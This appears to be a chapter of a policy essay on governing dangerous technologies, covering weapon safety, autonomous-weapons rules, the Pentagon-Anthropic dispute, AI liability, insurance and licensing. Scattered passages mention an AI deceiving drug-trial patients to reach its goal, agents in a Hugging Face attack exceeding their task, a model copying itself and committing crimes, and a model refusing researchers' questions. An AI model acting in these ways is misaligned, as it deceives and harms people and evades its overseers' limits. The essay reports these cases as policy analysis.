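No American nuclear weapon has set off a nuclear explosion by accident, and engineers deserve much of the credit. From 1968 the official standard required less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion if a weapon was in a crash or fire, but many older weapons did not meet it. In 1974 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety equipment, warned the government that some of those carried by aircraft needed replacing or modifying. Until 1990 the Air Force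 kept one of these types, a short-range missile, on bombers standing ready for take-off. It removed the missiles only after the heads of the weapons laboratories had raised the problem with Congress and newspapers had reported it.

The difference from the reactors comes partly from what the military wanted. A submarine with a faulty reactor is useless in war as well as dangerous in peace, so safety and performance mostly went together. A nuclear weapon has to explode whenever the president orders it and never otherwise, but every extra lock makes it slightly more likely to fail in war. Responsibility for weapon safety was also divided between the laboratories, which understood the dangers, and the armed services, which kept the weapons and paid for many of the changes. Sandia's engineers could recommend a repair but had nothing like Rickover's power to stop the work.

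Political scientist Scott Sagan studied the military's records for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many dangerous incidents that the official histories had played down. He argued that secrecy and loyalty within military organisations make it hard for them to learn from near misses. The navy's reactor programme, which was also secret, shows that this isn't inevitable. It had an office with the power to stop work, inspectors who didn't answer to the people they inspected, and leaders who stayed long enough to live with the results of their decisions. The Sverdlovsk laboratory had no such safeguards that could protect the public, and those for nuclear weapons were weaker or came late.

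### Three futures for nanotechnology

Governments sometimes have to decide whether the military should control a new technology. Reynolds compared prohibiting molecular manufacturing, restricting it to the military, and allowing civilian research under modest regulation.

He thinks a ban would fail for several reasons. It would be hard to define, because a narrow ban would miss research that could easily lead to the forbidden machines, while a broad one would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Researchers could hide their work, since they need only computers and microscopes that some laboratories build for themselves. Approving every borderline project would take a large bureaucracy. Worst of all, a ban that stopped 99.999% of research might leave the rest to hostile governments, and nobody else would know how to defend against them.

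Military control would leave at least one government that had the technology and could respond. But Reynolds thinks it would also bring secrecy to ordinary research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some ideas about nuclear weapons are "born classified", or secret from the moment someone thinks of them. Reynolds repeats the story of a small company that applied for a patent and then couldn't legally look at its own invention until its staff had been investigated and cleared. He also expects military nanotechnology to be less safe, because open civilian use would expose more faults. He fears that officials with a monopoly on cures for cancer or old age could trade access to them for political support.

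Reynolds therefore prefers the third option, modelled on early genetic engineering. In the 1970s biologists worried they might create dangerous microbes and agreed to postpone some experiments. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to work out safety guidelines, which became rules for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Many private companies followed them voluntarily. The feared epidemics never came, the rules became looser with experience, and a large industry grew up. Reynolds calls this the most successful case of technology control in the twentieth century.

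For nanotechnology, he would add physical safeguards, such as making self-copying devices depend on ingredients that don't exist in nature. He would rely mainly on professional ethics, because colleagues can notice misconduct that a government inspector would miss.

Reynolds's case against secrecy is stronger than his case for self-regulation. The Asilomar meeting took place only a month before the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, while the Soviet Union was recruiting scientists to apply the same techniques to weapons. The Asilomar guidelines worked well on researchers who wanted to be careful and depended on public grants, but they had no effect on the Soviet programme, Biopreparat. Reynolds says the main danger of nanotechnology is deliberate abuse, which is the danger professional ethics is least able to prevent.

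Companies were also less cooperative than biologists. A few years after Reynolds wrote, the British and American governments asked nanomaterial companies to volunteer safety data, but most did not.

The navy's reactors weaken his claim that military technology is bound to be less safe. His point about civilian experience holds for products whose faults hurt their users, but selling a free-living replicator openly wouldn't reveal its faults until it was too late. His three futures can also happen at once, since a country can encourage civilian research while running a secret military programme that the civilian rules may not cover. Nielsen similarly thinks that whatever safeguards are possible for AI models that design viruses, military organisations such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, will build versions without them.

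Reynolds is probably right that open research under light rules is better than the other two options while a technology is young and mostly harmless. That approach would need outside inspection of both military and civilian laboratories once anyone came close to building a dangerous machine.

### Rules for weapons that choose their targets

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones aren't autonomous in this sense, because a human operator still chooses the targets.

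The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, though some defensive systems are exempt.

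Like the better parts of naval practice, the directive requires approval from people above the project. But the reviewers belong to the same department that wants the weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent, and a future secretary could rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The directive also gives no rights to foreign civilians, who would be the most likely victims of a mistake.

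Countries have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 treaty on particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. A conference of the treaty's members in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

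Most of the 128 member countries arrived in favour of a binding agreement, but The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that any decision needed the consent of all of them. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to write under its plan (IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* gives NPR's account). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a pro-treaty newsletter article, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning it still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three the countries had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and had dropped the mention of prohibitions.

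The countries with the most advanced weapons therefore kept a veto over any rule that would bind them. A binding treaty would have been better, but the Soviet programme shows that a government can sign one and ignore it if nobody is allowed to inspect.

### A customer that wants fewer safeguards

The military buys most of its AI from companies that also sell to the public, so it can affect how safe their products are. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over limits on the use of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200m and had relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but it still prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic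 Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department from a later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar terms, and Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using them.

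Both sides had a safety argument. Anthropic said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that a model with too many restrictions might refuse to work during an operation and get soldiers killed. There is also a reasonable argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how a country fights. A military buyer will naturally care more about a model that stops working, which endangers its own troops, than about a weapon that picks the wrong target, which mostly endangers civilians and other bystanders.

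The courts have disagreed about Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply risk, which he based on two separate laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one of them as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier. But MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she didn't believe the department feared sabotage, partly because Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology only days before designating it a risk.

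On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the first law requires a supplier to have bad motives and the second, in the majority's view, does not. For the majority, a reasonable possibility that Claude would prove unreliable was enough. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case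 Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it.

The dispute shows that a government can take other customers away from a supplier that refuses to change its product, which few private customers could do. Anthropic could easily have afforded to lose the $200m contract, which was worth little more than a day of its third-quarter revenue of $17bn. But Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, until Judge Lin blocked that order. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

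Other AI companies can see what Anthropic lost through its restrictions, so even one that shares its doubts about autonomous weapons may now accept "any lawful use", particularly if a rival would take the contract anyway. If the government specifies a military version of a model in enough detail, the developer may also be able to use the contractor defence from the Boyle case when the design causes harm. That defence would fit a general-purpose model less well, because the government didn't specify its design.

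A government can also use its buying power to make products safer. American DNA companies now have to screen their orders if they want to sell to scientists with federal grants. Rickover put inspectors in his suppliers' factories and rejected poor work, and the companies that built his reactors had to meet his standards or lose the business. He knew the technology as well as they did, and a bad reactor would have hurt American sailors. A military that buys AI for its own logistics or aircraft maintenance has similar reasons to insist on reliability, but those reasons are much weaker when the product's faults would mainly hurt strangers.

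The government would also have a conflict of interest if it regulated companies whose most powerful models it wanted for itself. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem, because it was supposed to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

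## Making companies pay: liability and compulsory insurance

A government can leave a dangerous technology to private companies and still change how much they pay for accidents they cause. Legislators and courts have to decide whether victims must prove carelessness, whether damages may exceed the harm done, and whether companies must carry insurance. Legislators can also tax the risk directly instead of relying on lawsuits.

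| Measure | Which of the five questions it helps with | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Who suffers: strangers can claim without proving carelessness | A company that victims can identify and that can pay |
| Punitive damages for risks taken | Ability to pay, and whether anyone would be left: the company pays before the disaster | Smaller accidents that reach court |
| Compulsory insurance | Ability to pay, and delay: premiums fall due every year | An insurer that can judge the risk |
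| Danger tax | All five in principle, since nobody has to sue | A way to measure danger in advance |

### Whether carelessness matters

Under a negligence rule, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company neglected and that would have prevented the injury. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, expects this to be extremely difficult for people harmed by AI, because often nobody knows what would have made the system safe. Courts also don't count deciding not to build the system as a reasonable precaution.

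Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence. American courts already apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon ones that put others at serious risk even when everyone is careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. A judge could put training some AI systems in the same category, or a state legislature could do so by law.

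Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so liability gives it no reason to hold back a product that stays dangerous however well it is made. Strict liability makes the company take those accidents into account too. It also lets the company decide which precautions are worth taking, which helps when the company knows more than the government does. But Shavell found that a company that can't pay for the harm it causes may take more care under negligence.

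Several companies may contribute to the same accident, for example if one builds an AI model, a second adapts it and a third sells it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that most American states let a victim collect the full damages from any one of the companies responsible, which can then recover part of the money from the others. Victims therefore need to find only one solvent defendant. But a company that did little wrong can end up paying the full damages, as many asbestos defendants complained.

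### Charging for a disaster that hasn't happened

Ordinary damages compensate the victim for the harm done. They can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it or leave no working courts, and Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI would come from such disasters. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10bn. That would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the $10m that American regulators use as the value of a life.

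Weil's solution is to use smaller accidents to charge companies for the larger ones they risked. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some of them, and several fall ill and sue. The damage is limited, but the company has released a system that lies to achieve its goals, and it couldn't have been sure that the lies would do no worse harm. The court would order compensation for the patients, plus punitive damages for the worse outcomes that the company had risked.

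Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10tn loss. The average loss is $10m a year, but no court could collect damages for such a disaster. Suppose the system also has a 1% chance each year of causing a lesser mishap that reaches court. To make the company expect to pay $10m a year, courts would have to award $1bn in punitive damages for each mishap.

Weil's general formula for the punitive damages in one victim's case is:

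S = N × (Cₚ ÷ Cₜ) × (Eₚ ÷ Eₐ)

N is the expected loss from disasters that courts can't deal with, here $10m a year. Cₚ is the victim's own loss, and Cₜ is the total loss expected beforehand from mishaps that courts can deal with. If the mishap does $5m of damage, Cₜ is 1% of that, or $50,000, and Cₚ ÷ Cₜ is 100. If the last fraction is 1, the formula gives $1bn.

It matters that Cₜ is the loss expected beforehand. Weil suggests at one point that a jury could instead add up the harm the system has actually done. In this example that harm would be $5m, so the punitive damages would fall to $10m, and the company would expect to pay only $100,000 a year for a $10m risk.

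In the last fraction, Eₚ measures how far precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. If a precaution that halves the chance of the injury also halves the chance of disaster, Eₚ is 1. If it cuts the chance of disaster by only 10%, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average Eₚ across all the mishaps the system might cause, so damages are higher for mishaps closely related to the disaster.

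The fraction only compares mishaps with one another. If a system can cause only one kind of mishap, Eₚ and Eₐ are equal, and the formula gives $1bn however weak the mishap's connection with the disaster is. A court would therefore first have to establish that the connection is real. Otherwise the company would pay a great deal for a faulty product and have no particular reason to prevent the catastrophe.

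The formula does guard against companies fixing only the visible problem. If a company halves the chance of the mishap but leaves the chance of disaster unchanged, Cₜ halves and the damages double to $2bn, so it still expects to pay $10m a year. If it instead halves the chance of disaster, the damages fall to $500m.

This defence fails once the mishap becomes very rare. At a chance of 0.01% a year, the damages would have to be $100bn, which few companies could pay and no insurer would cover. A company that eliminated the mishap would pay nothing. Weil accepts that his scheme wouldn't work well if the people running AI companies expected few small accidents before a large one. He also worries that they would work hard to remove the warning signs and do much less about the catastrophe. Karnofsky has a similar fear about training that removes only the misbehaviour people can see.

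### Could a jury do it?

Experts disagree widely about the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. If one witness's estimate is 100 times higher than another's, the punitive damages in the example could be $1bn or $100bn. Weil replies, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that every way of reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk. This is true, but a rule that requires a fairly cheap test can make sense across a wide range of estimates, whereas the damages change in proportion to the estimate.

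He also told AXRP that individual juries needn't be accurate, as long as they are right on average. That works only if the company can pay the high awards, because bankruptcy limits what it pays when juries overestimate the damages but doesn't correct their underestimates. If half of juries awarded $2bn and the other half nothing, the average award would be $1bn, but a company with $1bn in assets would pay only $500m on average.

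The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler version, in which damages would rise by a fixed formula for each item the accident matched on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary, and points out that many of the items, such as whether a system improves itself, are matters of degree. But a company could still use the formula to estimate what it would owe.

American law doesn't currently allow either version. A court can order punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the constitution limits how far they can exceed the compensation. In the worked example they are 200 times as large. There is also no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil therefore thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to adopt his idea. A legislature could also announce the rule before the first accident, which a court can't do. He was still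 presenting the framework as a proposal in February 2026, in a talk that Harvard Law School announced as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face five months later looks like the sort of accident he has in mind, because it did limited damage and involved agents that knew they had gone beyond their task. It also exposed a practical weakness in the scheme, which depends on somebody suing, because the main victim chose not to.

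### Taxing the danger

In the same example, the government could charge the company $10m a year instead of making it pay after the mishap. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and a carbon tax is the usual example. On average the company would pay as much as under Weil's scheme, but it would pay every year, whether or not an accident happened or anyone sued.

Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, thinks AI is a poor candidate for one. Carbon dioxide suits a tax because a tonne is easy to measure and does the same damage whoever emits it, while victims of climate change would have to sue almost the whole world. He expects lawsuits to suit AI better, because a victim can often tell which system caused the harm. Two AI systems of the same size may be very unequally dangerous, so a tax on size would charge a careful company as much as a careless one. Weil adds that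 if officials could measure a system's danger accurately before release, they could simply decide whether to allow it.

The United States has a related scheme for vaccines. After lawsuits threatened to cause shortages, Congress passed a law in 1986 that limits manufacturers' liability and compensates injured people from a tax on each dose. The fund pays victims without a trial over who was careless, but the tax per dose is no lower for a manufacturer whose vaccine is safer.

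Trout has suggested another form of the tax, in which the government insures against disasters too large for private companies and charges each AI developer according to its risk. There would be no payout for a disaster that killed everyone, but the aim is to make developers pay for the risk, and the government could spend the money on safety. The idea is attractive if officials can set the price sensibly, but governments have struggled to do so. American flood insurance has long had pricing problems, and the federal terrorism insurance programme charges essentially flat rates.

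### When an insurer does more than collect premiums

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that no longer pays for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance makes an industry safer only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

An insurer can adjust the premium, inspect premises, refuse cover, or make the company bear the first part of any loss. It can also decline to pay a claim if the company broke the safety rules in its policy. Some insurers also fund research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. Competing car makers would have had trouble producing credible ratings themselves.

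The $5bn company in the earlier example could cause a $100bn disaster, but wouldn't spend $50m a year to cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose the law made it buy $20bn of cover, which Trout considers about the most that private insurers could provide for one company. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, and assuming that every disaster leads to a claim, the premium would be $200m a year without the safeguard and $20m with it, so spending $50m on the safeguard would cut the company's premium by $180m.

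The same measure does less for DNA screening. Without it, a supplier with £200m of assets has a financial reason to screen only if screening cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by more than about 1 in 190. If the supplier had to carry £10bn of insurance, that threshold would fall to about 1 in 9,500. This is a big improvement, but screening would benefit society overall if it cut the chance by more than 1 in 1.9 million.

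Both calculations assume that the insurer notices the safeguard and lowers the premium, but many insurers don't. Trout collects cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to cooperate on safety, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information that might be used against them in court. The person who sells a policy may also earn a bonus this year and leave the claims to a successor. In such cases insurance does little to improve safety, and it lets the customer worry less about the risk.

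The cover would usually have to be compulsory, since a company has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Weil sees another advantage in giving a more cautious party, the insurer, a say in the decision. The head of an AI company may dismiss talk of catastrophe as nonsense, but he would still have to persuade an insurer to sell him a policy he could afford. The government would decide how much cover a given system needed instead of simply allowing or forbidding it.

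However, the right amount of cover is difficult to set. If the law required enough for the worst case, no insurer would offer it, and the requirement would amount to a ban. American property and liability insurers together have a financial cushion of roughly $1.1tn, about a ninth of the $10tn loss in the kind of disaster Weil describes. Requiring only the cover that insurers sell today would leave most of that loss uninsured.

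### Where AI companies are least careful

Trout finds that AI companies have the weakest incentives to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. His example is a model that copies itself to other computers during testing and commits several major crimes before anyone stops it. He sees much less for insurers to do about small, frequent faults or faults that hurt customers.

He gives several causes. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals can use the results. Companies are racing for customers, and one company's disaster would damage every company's reputation. Founders of young companies also tend to be optimistic. He finds little sign that the biggest AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning too short of assets to pay the damages a court could award against them.

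That last finding depends on the size of the damages. Trout asks whether a company could survive damages of $20bn, because insurers couldn't cover much more. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. In 2025 he thought Anthropic might well not, but it has since raised about four times that amount in a single share sale. In a $10tn disaster, however, all of these companies would be judgment-proof, and private insurance would make hardly any difference.

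Trout would require insurance only for catastrophic risks and only from the few leading developers. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by its customers. Such an insurer wouldn't have to undercut competitors, and it could pay for safety research knowing that all its customers would benefit. He would bar developers from using insurers they wholly own, since a developer's losses would then stay within the same business. He thinks a broad requirement to insure against everything, with low coverage limits, would be much worse. His employer insures AI companies and could profit from a compulsory scheme, but the narrow version he favours leaves out the routine business that most insurers would want.

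### The American nuclear scheme

The United States has used compulsory insurance for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of a large reactor must accept liability for all damages that courts award to the public, and must give up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the Act limits what the industry has to pay.

The first layer of money is private insurance. Each nuclear site must carry $500m of it, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1m for this cover in 2025, or 0.22% of the maximum payout.

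If damages go above $500m, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. Each can owe up to about $158m per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) works out the total:

$500m + (95 × $165.9m) = about $16.3bn

Above that cap, Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims more, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Victims might also have to wait, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7m a year per reactor. At that rate, the shared layer, without its surcharge, would take more than six years to pay out in full.

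No accident has yet used the shared layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a group lawsuit. They paid about $71m in total, and the last case ended in 2003.

The shared layer gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their reactors, which may be part of why the industry's own inspection body has a good reputation. But owners owe the same share whether they run their reactors well or badly, so the layer itself doesn't reward safety.

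Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed something similar for AI. If one company caused more damage than it could pay for, the other leading companies would cover the rest. He argues in Lawfare that regulators alone move too slowly to keep up with the technology. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula based partly on computing power and AI revenue could estimate (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Those figures mainly measure a company's size, though, so unless the formula also counted precautions, a large careful company might pay more than a small reckless one.

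### Is the cap a subsidy?

People have argued for decades about the nuclear cap, which critics say spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. The economist Anthony Heyes (2002) argues in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* that private investors generally choose well between technologies if they face the full consequences, but a cap shields them from some of those consequences. Supporters answer that victims get a guaranteed fund and don't have to pursue a bankrupt company through the courts. The industry also says it wouldn't build new American reactors without the cap.

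The cap is a subsidy in the sense that owners would otherwise have to buy more insurance or risk more of their own money. The size of the subsidy is disputed. The Congressional Budget Office, writing when the limit was about $10bn, thought it was small. An older government estimate, quoted by Grist, put it at roughly $30m per reactor a year in 1991 dollars.

Estimates can differ this much because they depend on the odds of an accident the country has never had. Suppose an accident did $100bn of damage, leaving $83.7bn above the cap. The cap is worth about $84,000 a year per reactor to the owner if the annual chance of such an accident at each reactor is one in a million, and $8.4m if it is one in 10,000.

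The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The same accident in the United States would have a higher limit of $47.8bn, because three reactors released radiation, but that is still only about half of the damage. The scheme therefore works well for an accident like Three Mile Island but would only partly cover a much worse one.

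New reactor designs could widen the gap. The company NuScale has a commercial design for a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, each below the 100-megawatt threshold for the shared layer. The whole plant would need at most $74m of private insurance. The federal government would pay for damage above that, up to a total of $560m.

### What insurers will cover

Most AI companies already have some insurance. Trout describes policies that may pay if an AI agent gives a customer wrong information, injures someone as part of a physical product or, less often, makes a data breach worse. Few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call this unstated coverage "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them in the 2010s, when older policies turned out to cover computer attacks. If a policy's wording is ambiguous, American courts usually side with the policyholder.

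Insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for claims involving generative AI. A few specialised businesses, however, were starting to sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Trout's account ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover how far either trend went in 2026.

Catastrophes were mostly uninsured even before the new exclusions. Ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If a company with a $5m limit suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5m in total, not $5m per lawsuit.

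An insurance exclusion can make a company more or less careful, depending on whether it could pay for an accident itself. A rich company that loses its cover has more reason to prevent accidents, because it now has to pay for them. A company that couldn't pay has no more reason to fear a lawsuit than before, and it no longer faces an insurer's inspections and premiums.

### What liability does to new products

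Companies often warn that lawsuits will stop them from inventing useful things. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* reviews the evidence, including three studies by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo.

The first concerns CT scanners, which use X-rays to make images of the inside of the body. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital admitted that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The New York Times published over 20 articles on this and similar accidents. Afterwards, patent applications for radiation safety rose by more than 100% compared with other areas of the same technology. Manufacturers also brought back an old method of constructing images that needed far more computing but could cut the dose by up to 80–90%.

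Publicity mattered more here than the threat of lawsuits. Doctors had underestimated the radiation their patients received, and once they knew better they were willing to accept slower scans. The hospitals had set up the machines wrongly, and the courts cleared the manufacturers. The case is therefore better evidence for market feedback from informed buyers than for liability.

The second study does concern liability, which in this case reduced innovation. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product failed. Patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and other suppliers followed, because the sales were too small to justify the risk. Patent filings by implant makers then fell by about 35% relative to those for other medical devices. Congress protected the suppliers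 in 1998, and innovation recovered a few years later.

Liability more often seems to encourage safety. A study of large American manufacturers in the early 1980s found that they invested more in safer products as the cost of liability rose, unless that cost was exceptionally high. In their third study, Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices in states that had limited lawsuits against doctors, probably because doctors with less to fear bought less equipment for preventing mistakes. Businesses that use AI might similarly demand safer models if they had to pay for the harm the models caused.

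Weil's $1bn awards would be exceptionally high, so they could well drive some companies out of AI or deter suppliers of chips and data. He would accept some of this, since he wants companies to wait if they aren't confident that their systems are safe. But judging by the implant case, careful companies may have to leave along with careless ones.

### Signs that it isn't working

Some failures show up before any disaster does:

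- Insurers exclude the accident that the law was meant to deal with, or cap their payments far below its likely cost.
- The premium stays the same when a company adds a safeguard or drops one. The company then has no more reason to be careful than it had without insurance, and possibly less.
- A company moves its dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little. The parent keeps the profits, and victims can usually sue only the subsidiary. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* took up this question for nuclear plants owned by limited liability companies, each of which could at the time owe $95.8m per plant after somebody else's accident. A law can require the parent to guarantee such debts.
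- Large suppliers refuse to deal with a whole industry because they can't tell its safe companies from its dangerous ones.
- Victims sue dozens of companies because they can't tell which one harmed them. Better records can help with this, for example if DNA suppliers have to keep their orders on file for years. Records won't help much if the harm comes from know-how that many AI companies developed together, or from nanotubes that a worker breathed in at six different factories.

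## Making companies submit to checks: licences and outside inspectors

Liability and insurance make carelessness more expensive, but the company still decides how careful to be. A government can take away part of that decision by making the company satisfy a licensing body or an outside inspector before it goes ahead. Insurers already inspect some of their customers in this way. If a disaster would be too large to insure, or would leave nobody to sue, a check beforehand may be the only pressure on the company to take care before it is too late.

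### Four designs

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who inspects | Who can stop a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| State approval before sale | The government | The government, often using the company's own test results | The government, one product at a time |
| Licensing of the developer | The government | The government | The government, which can suspend all of the company's work |
| Industry self-policing | The companies together | Experts from other companies | Usually only the company itself |
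| Regulatory market | The government sets the result, and inspectors choose the method | Private inspectors that the government licenses and the company picks | The inspector, or the government behind it |

Medicines are the best-known products that need state approval. Since 1938 American manufacturers have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before they sell it. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, because she thought the evidence of its safety was too weak. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. Customers couldn't have protected themselves, because nobody saw the harm until many people had taken the drug.

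Unlike approval before sale, a licence can cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed requiring both for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that a company worth $1bn or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and get government approval for each high-risk system before release. The proposal is still only an outline and doesn't define "AI company".

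The regulatory market is the newest of the four designs. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set targets and license several private regulators. Every AI company would have to hire one, but could choose which. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper and better ways to check AI systems. The government would hold them all to the same targets for protecting the public, because otherwise they could win clients by being lenient. In a later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark say they don't expect the idea to work in all circumstances.

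### What honesty costs an inspector

Suppose an inspector finds a serious fault in a client's product. If it fails the product, it loses a contract worth $10m. If it passes the product, it keeps the contract, but there is a one in five chance that somebody discovers its leniency. Honesty pays only if:

0.2 × penalty > $10m

The penalty therefore has to exceed $50m. If somebody discovered half of all such cases, a penalty of just over $20m would be enough.

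An inspection firm can also be judgment-proof. A firm with just $30m in assets has a reason to be honest only if its chance of being caught is above one in three.

The government could instead take away the inspection firm's licence. A firm with six clients like this one would then lose $60m if somebody discovered its leniency, so it would do better to be honest, though a firm with only one client would still do better to be lenient and risk discovery. But a very large inspector may be too important to close. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms remained to audit the biggest companies, so prosecutors had good reason to avoid destroying another.

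A simpler solution is to stop the client from choosing and paying its inspector. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings as just below the legal limit when they were really above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show which mattered most.

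### Paying inspectors to be careful

Governments that want careful inspectors may also have to pay them, because good inspection is expensive and the companies that hire inspectors may prefer lax ones. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two payment schemes in a mathematical model of a regulatory market.

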